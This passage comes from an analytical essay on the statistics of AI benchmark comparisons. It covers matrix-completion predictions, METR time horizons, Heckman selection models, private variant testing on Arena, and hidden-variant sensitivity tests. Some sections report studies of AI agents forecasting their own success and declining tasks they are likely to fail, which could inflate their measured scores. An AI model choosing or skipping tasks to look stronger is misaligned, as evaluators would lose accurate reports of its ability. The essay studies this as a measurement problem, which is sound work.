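For example, suppose ten benchmarks are equally hard for most models. A new model scores 70% on six of them and 50% on the other four, and its developer publishes only the six good results. If we hide one of the six and predict it from the other five, we get 70%, which is correct. The same method predicts about 70% for the four unpublished results, which is 20 points too high. Hiding more of the published scores would not reveal the error, because the developer selected all of them in the same way.

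The danger applies here because developers supplied much of the data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say in one place that about half the scores come from outside the model's own developer, but in another that four in five come from the developer's materials. When sources disagreed, they preferred the developer's release announcement to independent leaderboards. They acknowledge that popular models and benchmarks are overrepresented, which violates the usual assumptions of matrix completion. They also say that BenchPress predicts what the public record would suggest rather than what a controlled test would find.

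The 90% intervals have the same limitation, since Zeng and Papailiopoulos calibrated them on known scores. BenchPress also worked on tables built from other collections, including HELM, a Stanford project that runs models on a common set of tests. Its performance on those tables is somewhat better evidence, because developers have less control over which results appear in them. A direct check would be to run the tests for randomly chosen empty cells and compare the results with the predictions. Even a few dozen runs would show whether the predictions for unpublished scores tend to be too high.

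### Human working time as a measure of difficulty

The ECI and BenchPress both learn how hard a benchmark is from the scores of AI models. METR's time horizon instead measures difficulty by how long a task takes a person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. METR gives the formula as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}$$

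Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* multiplied by (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>. For example, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours.

METR uses about 230 tasks from some 80 families of related tasks, and typically runs each model eight times on each task. The task difficulties come from people, so METR can fit each model separately, and adding a new model doesn't change the older ones' results, unlike in the ECI. In principle, METR could also compare two models tested on entirely different tasks, even with no other system to link them.

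Comparing horizons from separate fits requires that tasks that take humans the same time be equally hard for AI systems in both sets. If the one-hour tasks in a new set suit AI systems better than those in an old set, models tested on the new set will get horizons that are too long. The separate fits wouldn't show this. Detecting it would require running the same models on both sets, so the comparison would still need a link between them.

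### How the time horizon depends on tasks and curves

A March 2026 METR analysis examined how much the estimates depend on such choices. Claude Opus 4.6 then had the longest 50% horizon, at about 12 hours, and its estimate was among the most sensitive to these choices.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | Opus 4.6 falls from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min |
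| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 to 9 hours |
| Use other reasonable curves | Recent models fall by up to 35% |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | Recent models fall by 10% to 15% |
| Correct for errors in the human times | Leading models fall by perhaps 30%, though anything from 0% to 60% is possible |

Leaving out the public tasks could change a ranking. Most models' horizons moved by only 5% to 10% when METR did this, so a rival whose horizon stayed at 9 hours would rank behind Opus 4.6 on the full set but ahead of it on the private tasks. Almost all of the drop in Opus 4.6's horizon came from five public tasks in AI research, on which it did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and the model was also strong on similar tasks elsewhere. The high scores therefore look genuine, but these five tasks have a large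 effect on the model's measured horizon.

The second change gives a model more successes but, strangely, shortens its 50% horizon. The formula predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few careless mistakes there flatten the fitted curve, which then reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those mistakes makes the curve steeper, which shortens the 50% horizon but nearly doubles the 80% horizon. METR found that giving all models the same slope best predicted results on unseen task families, which suggests that there is too little data to estimate a separate slope for each model.

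Human times are also a rough measure. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. When nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates its length, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are the most likely to have been overestimated, which tends to inflate the horizons of the best models.

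METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of the modelling choices. It accounts for this uncertainty by resampling task families, tasks and attempts, and the resulting confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions. The intervals don't account for kinds of work that the tasks leave out.

The time horizon and the ECI broadly agree. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with known horizons to fit a line relating the two measures, then checked it on the rest. Their capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with 75% for scores on GPQA Diamond alone. Some agreement was inevitable, because newer models tend to do better on both measures. Repeating the check with the current index would be partly circular, because Epoch AI now includes METR's time horizons among its 59 benchmarks.

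The bigger difficulty for the time horizon is that models are becoming too capable for the available tasks. None of METR's tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. Once a model solves most of the longest ones, the tasks no longer show where its success rate drops to 50%, and the estimate depends increasingly on the assumed curve. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on a single demanding task, which was to speed up the training of a small language model on a limited budget.

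## Correct for tasks chosen because success was likely

A difficulty estimate describes a task regardless of which system attempts it, but whoever chooses the tasks often knows how likely a particular system is to succeed on a particular task. An agent can inspect a bug and decline it, a user can hold back jobs her agent usually fails, and a developer can try out a system before deciding which tests to run. The results are then missing not at random, so an analyst needs extra information or must work out how much private knowledge it would take to change the ranking.

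### One hundred tasks that look alike

Suppose 100 tasks are identical in every recorded respect. Agent A attempts 60 and solves 45 (75%). Agent B attempts all 100 and solves 33 of the 60 that A attempted and 22 of the 40 that A skipped, which is 55% of each group. A fixed-effects or item response model therefore estimates that the two groups are equally hard and rates A well above B. But the same scores could arise in several ways.

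| How A's 60 tasks came to be chosen | Skipped tasks A would have solved | A's total out of 100 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| By chance | 30 of 40 | 75 | A |
| With fairly good knowledge of what A could solve | 10 of 40 | 55 | Tie |
| With better knowledge | 5 of 40 | 50 | B |

Adjusting for difficulty doesn't help because B's results show only how hard the tasks are for B, not which tasks suit A. A's worst-case bounds are 45 and 85, and B's 55 lies between them.

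The most useful information is how A does on some of the tasks it skipped. Suppose a tester picks 12 of the 40 skipped tasks at random, has A attempt them, and A solves 7. If A could solve only 10 of the 40, it would do that well about three times in a thousand, so A is almost certainly ahead on these 100 tasks. Without such a test, it helps to know who chose the tasks and what they had seen beforehand, or what success rate A predicted for each task before starting.

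### Weight the attempted tasks

Inverse-probability weighting makes each attempted task stand in for similar tasks that the system skipped. If π is the probability that the system attempts task *j*, given everything on record about the task, the estimated score on all *N* tasks is

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j\ \text{attempted}} \frac{y_j}{\pi_j}$$

Suppose the records do distinguish the 100 tasks after all, and half are short and half long. A attempted 45 of the 50 short tasks and solved 36, and attempted 15 of the 50 long ones and solved 9. Each short task gets a weight of 1/0.9, or 1.11, and each long one a weight of 1/0.3, or 3.33:

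$$\frac{36/0.9 + 9/0.3}{100} = 70\%$$

Stratifying by length gives the same answer. Weighting is more convenient with many recorded traits, because a regression can combine them into one probability per task. Both methods fail if the system never attempts some type of task, and weighted estimates become unstable if a few attempts carry very large weights.

Weighting also requires the results to be missing at random given the recorded traits. Suppose A could have solved only 2 of the 5 short tasks and 3 of the 35 long tasks that it skipped. A could then have solved 50 tasks in total, fewer than B, but its weighted score would still be 70%. The weighting counts the nine long tasks that A solved as 30 successes, although A could have solved only 12 of the 50 long tasks. Better estimates of the attempt probabilities would not help, because the weights in this example are already exact.

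### Heckman's two equations

The economist James Heckman dealt with the same problem in the 1970s. Wages are on record only for people who have jobs, and whether someone takes a job depends partly on the wage they could earn. Heckman's model has one equation for whether a result exists and another for the result itself. For a system's attempts and scores, they are

$$\text{attempt task } j \text{ if}\quad w_j\gamma + u_j > 0$$

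$$y_j = x_j\beta + \varepsilon_j \quad \text{(on record only if attempted)}$$

Here *w* is the recorded information that affects attempts, and *x* is the recorded information that affects scores. The terms *u* and ε are everything unrecorded. The model assumes that they follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ. If ρ is positive, the system tends to attempt tasks on which it does better than the records predict. The average score on attempted tasks is then

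$$E[y_j \mid \text{attempted}] = x_j\beta + \rho\sigma\,\lambda(w_j\gamma)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of ε. The last term is the bias from selection. The function λ, called the inverse Mills ratio, is larger for tasks that the system was less likely to attempt. With ρ at 0.5 and σ at 20 percentage points, the bias is about 2 points for tasks with a 90% chance of an attempt, 6 points at 60%, and 12 points at 30%.

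The simplest way to fit the model has three steps:

1. Use all the tasks, including the skipped ones, to estimate each task's chance of an attempt.
2. Calculate λ for each attempted task and add it to the regression for the scores.
3. Predict the score on every task from *x* alone, leaving out the λ term.

This version is for continuous scores, such as the share of a task's checks that a system passes. A related version is for results recorded only as success or failure.

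The second step needs an instrument, which is a variable that affects whether the system attempts a task but has no other effect on the result. Without one, λ depends on the same traits that predict the score, and the fit can separate the effect of those traits from the effect of selection only by relying on the assumed bell curves. In the example of 100 identical tasks, λ is the same for every task, so the fit cannot separate selection from ability at all.

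To see what an instrument adds, suppose tasks reach A at random in quiet or busy hours, 50 in each, and A declines more of them when the queue is long. In quiet hours A attempts 40 and solves 27 (68%). In busy hours it attempts 20 and solves 18 (90%). A's success rate is higher when it attempts fewer tasks, which suggests that it tends to decline the ones it is less likely to solve. Because the two sets of tasks are alike by chance, the 20 extra attempts in quiet hours produced 9 extra successes, a rate of 45%. The 10 tasks that A skipped even in quiet hours are presumably harder for it, so it would solve between none and 45% of them. That puts its rate on all tasks between 54% and 63%, a much narrower range than 45% to 85%, although it still includes B's 55%. Heckman's model gives a single estimate by using the bell curves to extend the trend to full coverage.

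This ignores sampling error, which is large with 50 tasks in each group. It also assumes that busy hours affect only the decision to attempt a task. If a busy server also makes A run out of time, the queue is not a valid instrument, and we can't rule that out from the score table alone.

### How the corrections did in a test

Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared these corrections on simulated data where the truth was known. Neural networks learned a curve from a sample that covered some regions thinly. Whether a point entered the sample depended partly on a hidden factor, which in the hardest condition had a correlation of 0.9 with the random part of the outcome. The table shows how often 90% prediction intervals contained the outcome in the thinly covered regions.

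| Method | Instrument available | No instrument |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.4% | 28.8% |
| Weighting by the true probabilities | 43.1% | |
| Heckman, fitted in steps | 88.9% | 40.3% |
| Heckman, both equations fitted together | 89.1% | 84.7% |

Weighting did worse than no correction because it gave the most weight to points from the thin regions, which the hidden factor had distorted most. Heckman's model almost reached 90% with an instrument. The 84.7% without one is misleading, because the intervals were very wide and the estimates at their centres were still badly off.

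Howe then applied the model to benchmark tables from Papers with Code, a site that collected results from research papers until 2025. These tables had no instrument. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimated correlation went to its limit of plus or minus 1, a sign that the fit had broken down. The other five estimates differed even in sign, with 0.87 for one pair of image benchmarks and −0.90 for machine translation. Howe calls this part "a methodological caution, not an estimate", and it should not be used to measure how selectively researchers report. The study is the work of one independent researcher, and the model worked most clearly on data generated to match its assumptions.

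Howe suggests page limits at conferences and journals, or dataset release dates, as possible instruments for benchmark tables. Page limits are plausible, since a short paper has room for fewer results. I doubt that release dates are a good choice in general, because a newer benchmark may be harder and is less likely to have leaked into training data, and both affect scores directly.

### Pupils who chose their exam questions

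Without an instrument, the comparison depends on how well the chooser could predict success on each task. Exam researchers have measured this by having pupils choose questions and then answer all of them.

*On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams* (Thissen, Wainer and Wang, 1993) had more than 200 chemistry students choose between paired multiple-choice questions and answer both. *A new item response theory model to adjust data allowing examinee choice* (Pena, Costa and Oliveira, 2018) describes one pair in which one question was much harder than the other. Only 20% of the students preferred the harder question, and they did far better on the easier one. The students who chose the easier question did better on both. The stronger students therefore also chose better, so if only the chosen questions had been answered, the other answers would not have been missing at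 random.

Thissen and colleagues concluded that a fair test can allow choice only when choice is unnecessary. Examiners have to adjust the marks for differences in difficulty, which requires answers to the questions that pupils chose to skip. If the adjustment works, picking an easier question gives no advantage. Wainer and Thissen (1994), in *On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing*, add that examiners who want to offer choice need results from an unselected sample of fully motivated pupils. They also conclude that no statistical method can put portfolios on a common scale, since every pupil may submit different work. A developer's showcase of an agent's best results has the same problem.

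Students can partly predict which essay topic they will do better on. *Choice Among Essay Topics* (Bridgeman, Morgan and Wang, 1996) found that history students scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on the topic they preferred, yet 32% of the students in US history and 29% in European history did better on the other topic. Scores on the preferred topic also correlated slightly more strongly with a separate measure of historical knowledge (0.40 against 0.34, and 0.52 against 0.44). Results on chosen tasks can therefore be good evidence of what someone knows, but they are a poor basis for comparing that person with someone who had no choice.

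Other evidence is mixed. *Examining the Impact of Examinee-Selected Constructed Response Items* (Patterson, 2013) reviews an experiment on a graduate admissions test in which people who chose their essay prompt scored only 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations higher than people who were assigned that prompt. Education Next's *More Facts, Fewer Hopes* quotes a study in which pupils scored lower on topics they liked more.

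The options can also differ a lot in difficulty. In *An investigation of the comparability of scores between optional questions*, He and Black compared similar pupils in English school exams from 2018 and 2019. In English literature, average marks on the easiest and hardest options differed by up to 13% of the marks available. More able pupils tended to choose the easier options, though not in every exam. Cambridge Assessment's *Spoilt for choice?* recommends avoiding choice within an exam paper unless there is a good reason, partly because statistical adjustment is difficult.

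Chosen tasks can distort the estimates even for tasks that everyone attempted. Pena and colleagues report a simulation in which 5,000 pupils answered 50 compulsory questions and chose one question from each of 75 pairs. When the pupils could tell which question they would get right, a Rasch model underestimated the difficulty of the optional questions and, to a lesser extent, the compulsory ones. An analyst with a solid set of shared tasks should therefore fit the model to those tasks first, then add the chosen tasks and see what changes.

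Modelling the choices directly takes far more data than AI evaluations have. One method estimates the probability of each combination of questions, and Pena and colleagues calculate that it would need more than 900 trillion pupils if each chose 20 questions out of 50. Their own method uses the questions that pupils tend to choose together as evidence of difficulty. It did well in simulations with 1,000 pupils, but a score table with a few dozen AI systems contains much less data.

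### Whether agents can predict their own success

An AI agent can select tasks in its own favour only if it can tell in advance which ones it will solve. Researchers measure this ability, called discrimination, with AUROC, which Ge and colleagues also used for their scaffold predictions. AUROC is the chance that a solved task had a higher forecast than a failed one, and guessing gives 0.5. It does not measure overconfidence. An agent that forecasts 90% for tasks it solves and 80% for tasks it fails discriminates perfectly, but it is overconfident if it solves few of them.

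Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Before any coding began, an agent built on the same model read the task and the code, without running anything, and forecast the chance of success. Discrimination was 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. These figures are rough because there were only 100 tasks, and the 95% interval for Claude runs from 0.49 to 0.78. Gemini's forecasts averaged 99%, although it solved 22% of the tasks, so it would skip almost none if it used these forecasts to choose.

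Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, also tested how models act on their forecasts. They offered each model nine coding contracts in sequence, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure, with tasks picked so that the model could solve about half. As failures accumulated, Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose, but it got no better at telling which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 barely changed how many it accepted and made almost no profit. Attempting few tasks is therefore weak evidence of skilful selection, because a system may simply have become more cautious.

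Related tests also suggest that agents skip too few tasks. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gave 17 leading models pairs of tasks, one to carry out and one to decline. On average, the models were right 21 percentage points more often on the tasks to carry out than on the tasks to decline. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) found that agents often kept working on tasks that were impossible with the tools they had.

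After a few steps of a task, an agent can sometimes predict its success much better than from the description alone. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) studied a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in a text game of household tasks. The model's forecasts were close to useless before the game gave any feedback. When it made forecasts after the first few steps, it succeeded on 55.7% of the quarter of tasks it was most confident about, compared with 20.1% of all tasks. Training the model on the outcomes of its own attempts made its forecasts useful from the first step. An agent that can drop a task after a few steps without the attempt counting can therefore select quite effectively for likely successes. Kaddour and colleagues found that forecasts did not consistently improve partway through the much harder coding tasks.

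An agent's ability to predict its own failures does not always bias the comparison. Hathidara found that the improvement came from recognising which tasks the agent would fail, rather than which attempts at the same task would fail. If those tasks are hard for every system and other systems have attempted them, a model of task difficulty can correct for an agent that avoids them. None of the models in these forecasting tests is among today's strongest, which may predict their own failures better.

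### How strong the selection would have to be

Sensitivity analysis starts from the result that would change the ranking and asks whether it is plausible. Suppose a system attempts a share *c* of the tasks and succeeds on a share *p* of those, while its rival attempts everything and succeeds on a share *r*. The two tie if the system's success rate on the skipped tasks would have been

$$q^* = \frac{r - c\,p}{1-c}$$

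For A and B, *q\** is (0.55 − 0.60 × 0.75)/0.40, or 25%. A's odds of success are 3 to 1 on the tasks it attempted and would have to be nine times lower, 1 to 3, on the ones it skipped for A to tie with B. If *q\** is negative, no amount of selection can reverse the order.

Expressing the same threshold in terms of discrimination makes it comparable with the measurements of agents' forecasts. Here discrimination describes A's decisions to attempt or skip tasks.

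| Skipped tasks A would solve | A's total | Discrimination | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 40 | 75 | 0.50 | A leads by 20 |
| 20 of 40 | 65 | 0.63 | A leads by 10 |
| 10 of 40 | 55 | 0.74 | Tie |
| 5 of 40 | 50 | 0.80 | B leads by 5 |
| 0 of 40 | 45 | 0.86 | B leads by 10 |

In the success-or-failure version of Heckman's model, the tie corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7 between the unrecorded reasons for attempting a task and for solving it.

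If A chose its tasks from their descriptions with a discrimination of 0.64, the figure for Claude Opus 4.5, it would still have solved about 19 of the 40 it skipped and would lead B by 64 to 55. At 0.78, the upper end of Claude's interval, B would be slightly ahead. Hathidara's agent would also have crossed the threshold if it had kept only the quarter of tasks it was most confident about, which gives a discrimination of about 0.78. A developer who picked the tasks after watching trial runs could come close to the bottom row. A's lead is therefore fairly safe if A chose from the task descriptions alone, but not if anyone had seen it work on the tasks first.

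The same calculation can be applied to OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison, in which gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of all the questions correctly and declined 52%, while o4-mini answered 24% correctly and declined almost none. The newer model would match o4-mini if it got about 4% of its declined questions right (2% to 6%, allowing for rounding). It was right on 46% of the questions it did answer, so the selection would have to be extremely strong for o4-mini to stay ahead. A tester could measure the newer model's accuracy on the declined questions by telling it to guess.

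## Allow for results that were never published

A developer who has watched trial runs can select more effectively than an agent predicting its own success, and readers may never learn of the trials. Some developers test many variants of a system and publish only the best score, which is then partly due to luck. Some report only the benchmarks on which a system scores well, which can mislead readers even if every published score is accurate.

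### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose all variants of a system have a true score of 60%, and each test gives either 55% or 65% with equal chance. A single test gives 60% on average. If the developer tests two variants and publishes the better score, that score is 55% only when both tests err downwards, which happens a quarter of the time. The average published score is therefore

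$$\tfrac14 \times 55\% + \tfrac34 \times 65\% = 62.5\%$$

With three variants it is 63.75%, although no variant is any better than the others.

If the errors instead follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of *N* scores exceeds the true score by *c*σ on average, where *c* depends only on *N*. The table shows this excess for a benchmark with a standard error of 5 percentage points, and for Arena scores, whose standard error is about 11 points with 1,000 votes and 6 with 3,000.

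| Identical variants tested | *c* | Benchmark, error of 5 points | Arena, 1,000 votes each | Arena, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | +2.8 | +6 | +4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | +7.7 | +17 | +10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | +10.0 | +22 | +13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | +11.2 | +25 | +14 |

These figures assume independent errors, but variants of one model tend to fail the same tasks. Their scores therefore differ less by chance, and picking the best one raises the reported score less. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

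Real variants also differ in quality, so part of the gain is genuine. Suppose the true Arena scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and each variant gets 3,000 votes. The best observed score will be about 42 points above the variants' average true score, with about 38 of those points coming from real differences in quality and about 4 from luck.

### Private testing before Llama 4

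Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 such tests and about 400 public models. To find out who was running the tests, Singh and colleagues collected battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had trained them. They identified 27 private variants from Meta, tested in the lead-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google. These counts are approximate because models don't always identify themselves correctly. Meta later made one model public, and Singh and colleagues report that it took second place on the leaderboard.

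The team also tried private testing itself, using models from Cohere. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising, as Arena correctly noted in its reply. But a developer who chose to publish the higher score would still have gained four places by luck.

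Two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is probably not all luck, if the margins of error were similar.

The paper's simulation of larger searches is harder to use because the paper's latest version reports inconsistent results. The summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants, but an appendix gives 50 points for 20. The bell-curve calculation implies that the variants' scores have a standard deviation of about 65 points in the first case and about 27 in the second. The Aya-Vision-32B gap fits the smaller figure better, but it is only one pair.

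The Llama 4 entry also differed from the model that Meta released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena said it would add the downloadable version. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. If so, no single model earned all the scores.

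### Arena's reply and its policy since

Arena's main objection was that the simulation mixes up luck with real differences between variants. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, says that helping developers find their best model is "part of a benchmark's job!" For identical variants, the two sides' estimates are fairly close. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points from testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The formula in the paper's appendix gives 17.7, but this is an upper bound, and the average gain for independent bell-curve errors is about 14.

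So Arena is right that luck alone cannot produce a gain of 50 or 100 points with that many votes. Singh and colleagues have a stronger case about what the ranking means. If one developer submits the best of 27 variants and another submits its only candidate, the leaderboard can show which of the two released models voters prefer, but it is weaker evidence about which developer builds better models in general or which model would do better on other work.

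Optimising for Arena can produce gains that don't carry over to other tests. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of one model with different shares of Arena data. The version with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site. The version with 70% Arena data won 49.9%, but its MMLU score was slightly lower, at 65.9% compared with 66.5%. Arena fairly objects that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the result does not show how much human votes would change. The experiment is still relevant to private testing because each private variant also brings its developer more prompts from Arena's users.

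Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, under a policy that had been public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025. It promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had 2,000 fresh votes.

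Arena adopted a broader but vaguer rule. According to its changelog, since September 18, 2025, it has tagged any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until the model has "enough" fresh votes. Fresh votes dilute the luck in the original score, but slowly if the old votes still count. With 27 identical variants and 3,000 votes each, the 13-point excess would still be about 8 points after 2,000 fresh votes. Counting only votes cast after the selection would remove the excess immediately.

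Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows multiple private variants. Arena gives the results privately to the developer, who can withdraw a model during testing. If a model appears on the leaderboard before its official release, the developer must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. This rule addresses the Llama 4 mismatch, but the policy does not require anyone to disclose how many variants a developer tried or what the rejected ones scored. Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be published permanently and for a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time.

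### How many hidden variants would overturn a lead

Readers usually don't know how many variants a developer tried. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore calculate how many it would take to make a published lead unconvincing:

1. Express the lead over a rival in standard errors.
2. Suppose that the developer tested *k* variants and that all of them are exactly as good as the rival. If no variant is truly better, this is the case in which luck is most likely to produce a lead.
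3. Calculate the chance that the best of the *k* would lead by at least the published margin.
4. Find the largest *k* for which this chance is no more than 5%.

A Bonferroni correction is a quick way to allow for unpublished variants, and it works however the variants are related. Let *p* be the chance that a single variant would show such a lead by luck. The lead is still significant at the 5% level if up to 0.05/*p* variants were tested.

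Yang and Chen applied their method to two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard. In the first version, only 3 of the 394 leads between neighbouring models from different developers passed a significance test, even before allowing for hidden variants. The table lists five of the leads they examined closely and adds the quick count for each.

| Model's place | Lead in standard errors | Variants allowed by the quick rule | Does the lead hold if there were 27? |
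|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, first | 2.61 | 11 | No |
| Version 1, second | 3.26 | about 90 | Yes, by the quick rule |
| Version 1, third | 1.81 | 1 | No |
| Version 2, first | 2.44 | 6 | No |
| Version 2, fourth | 3.01 | 38 | Yes |

The full method can allow more variants than the quick rule because it accounts for how similar they are. For first place in version 1, it allows 13 variants if their scores have a correlation of at least 0.42, and 17 if the correlation is at least 0.56. Including uncertainty in the other estimates reduces the 17 to 8. The third-placed model's lead does not hold with three variants.

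The correlation is hard to estimate. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU and GSM8K. Across all individual questions, the variants' results had a typical correlation of 0.90. For the average of the two benchmark scores, it was only 0.46, because GSM8K supplied 9% of the questions but 91% of the random variation in the average. Treating whole MMLU subjects, rather than single questions, as the random units raised the figure to 0.92. An outsider cannot measure the correlation among unpublished variants, so the quick rule is the safer choice.

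The figure of 27 variants comes from Meta's tests on Arena. Nobody knows how many variants the developers on the Open LLM Leaderboard tried, so a lead that fails the test at 27 variants may still be genuine. The method also assumes that the developer fixed the set of variants in advance. The guarantee doesn't cover a developer who uses each benchmark score to improve the next variant, which is an obvious way to use private tests.

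### Benchmarks that developers leave out

Choosing which benchmarks to publish can greatly affect a comparison even if every score is exact. Suppose two systems are equally good on average over ten benchmarks, but the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 4 points across benchmarks. A developer who publishes only the four most favourable results will typically show an average lead of about 3.6 points. The rival developer can do the same with its own best four, so each system appears to beat the other. Repeating the tests wouldn't correct this, because each system is better on the benchmarks its developer picked.

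*Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) measured how much such choices can affect a model's apparent rank in a different field, the forecasting of quantities such as prices over time. By choosing four datasets to suit each model, a researcher could present 46% of the models as the best and 77% as among the top three. These figures don't measure how often researchers do this.

There is less evidence about what AI developers do. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025), which compares three model families, found that the benchmarks reported for different families had limited overlap, and that they changed from one model to the next within a family. But an omission can have an innocent explanation. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no developer-reported scores on MMLU or MATH-500,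 a set of mathematics problems. Several leading models score above 90% on MMLU, so leaving it out is little evidence of weakness. The missing scores do make comparison harder for the Indian models, which have their strongest results on those two benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues looked for a systematic effect by comparing models' results on nine benchmarks that leading developers had reported at least once with results on ten that they had not. If developers were training for the reported benchmarks or publishing only flattering scores, models should look stronger on the nine. The difference was not statistically significant. This is somewhat reassuring about the field as a whole, but the test was small and would miss much of the selection that matters here. A benchmark that a developer reported for an old model and dropped for a new one would still be among the nine, because one published score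 was enough to include it.

### What a reader can check

A reader can check which benchmarks in the previous model's announcement are missing for the new model. It is reasonable to drop a benchmark if the old model scored 95% on it or if it has known faults. An omission is more suspicious if the old model scored 60%, rivals still report the benchmark, and the developer gives no reason for dropping it. Even then, cost or a change of focus could explain the omission, so the reader should treat the result as unknown and look for someone else's run.

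Pooling several developers' announcements also helps. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) combined the benchmark tables of five recent model releases and kept only benchmarks that at least two of them used. It did this to choose benchmarks to inspect for faults, but the same rule removes one developer's unusual picks from a comparison. Benchmarks that make several developers' models look better than they are would remain.

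Independent runs are better evidence than developers' own figures if the tester chose the benchmarks and publishes every result. They can also reveal differences in how developers test. *GardenBench* (2026) cites an older case in which outside researchers measured a Gemini model at 65.2% on MMLU, while Google's paper reported 71.8%. Both tests gave the model five worked examples, but other differences in setup could explain the gap, so it doesn't prove that Google picked a lucky run. An independent leaderboard can still have a selection problem if it lets developers test privately and decide which models to release, as Arena does.

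A reader can still ask the developer how many variants it tried, and whether the published score includes the results it used to choose among them. If the developer does not answer, the quick rule gives a rough guide. A lead of 2 standard errors holds only if the developer tried at most 2 variants, a lead of 2.5 if it tried at most 8, and a lead of 3 if it tried at most 37. The number of rejected variants does not matter if the chosen variant is tested again on tasks that played no part in the choice.

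## Test whether the ranking would flip

Even if developers publish every result, a ranking depends on which tasks the benchmark contains, how much weight each task gets, and which other systems are included. An analyst can test the ranking by changing one of these at a time and checking whether the order changes.

| Change | What a flip shows |
|---|---|
| Resample the tasks | The lead could be luck in the choice of tasks |
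| Leave out one task type or benchmark at a time | One part of the data decides the order |
| Change the weights | The order holds only for some target task sets |
| Combine the scores in another way | The order depends on whether the size of each win counts |
| Add or remove a system | The order of two systems depends on a third |
| Remove the most influential votes | A handful of votes decides the order |
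| Refit with another method | The order depends on a statistical assumption |

The analyst should choose the variations before seeing the results and report all of them, because anyone who tries enough variations can find one that flips a close ranking or a few that leave it intact.

### Resample the tasks

The bootstrap simulates a new benchmark by drawing tasks at random from the old one with replacement, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. Each draw includes every system's result on that task, which keeps the comparison paired.

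Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, use a version of this method to measure the winner's curse, the same upward bias that comes from publishing the best of several variants. It affects the top of a leaderboard even if each developer tests one system once. For a benchmark with 500 tasks, the method works as follows:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random, with replacement, and rank the systems on them.
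2. Subtract the winner's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the drawn tasks.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and average the differences.
4. Scale the average down, because a small sample contains more luck than the full benchmark.

With *m* tasks drawn from *N*, the adjustment is

$$\text{adjustment} = \sqrt{\frac{m}{N}} \times \text{average}\big(\text{winner's score in the draw} - \text{its score on all } N \text{ tasks}\big)$$

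Xu and colleagues set *m* to *N* to the power 0.9. Drawing all 500 would treat small gaps between the published scores as real, although they are partly luck. Smaller draws are noisier, so those gaps matter less. The same calculation gives an adjustment for second place, third place and so on.

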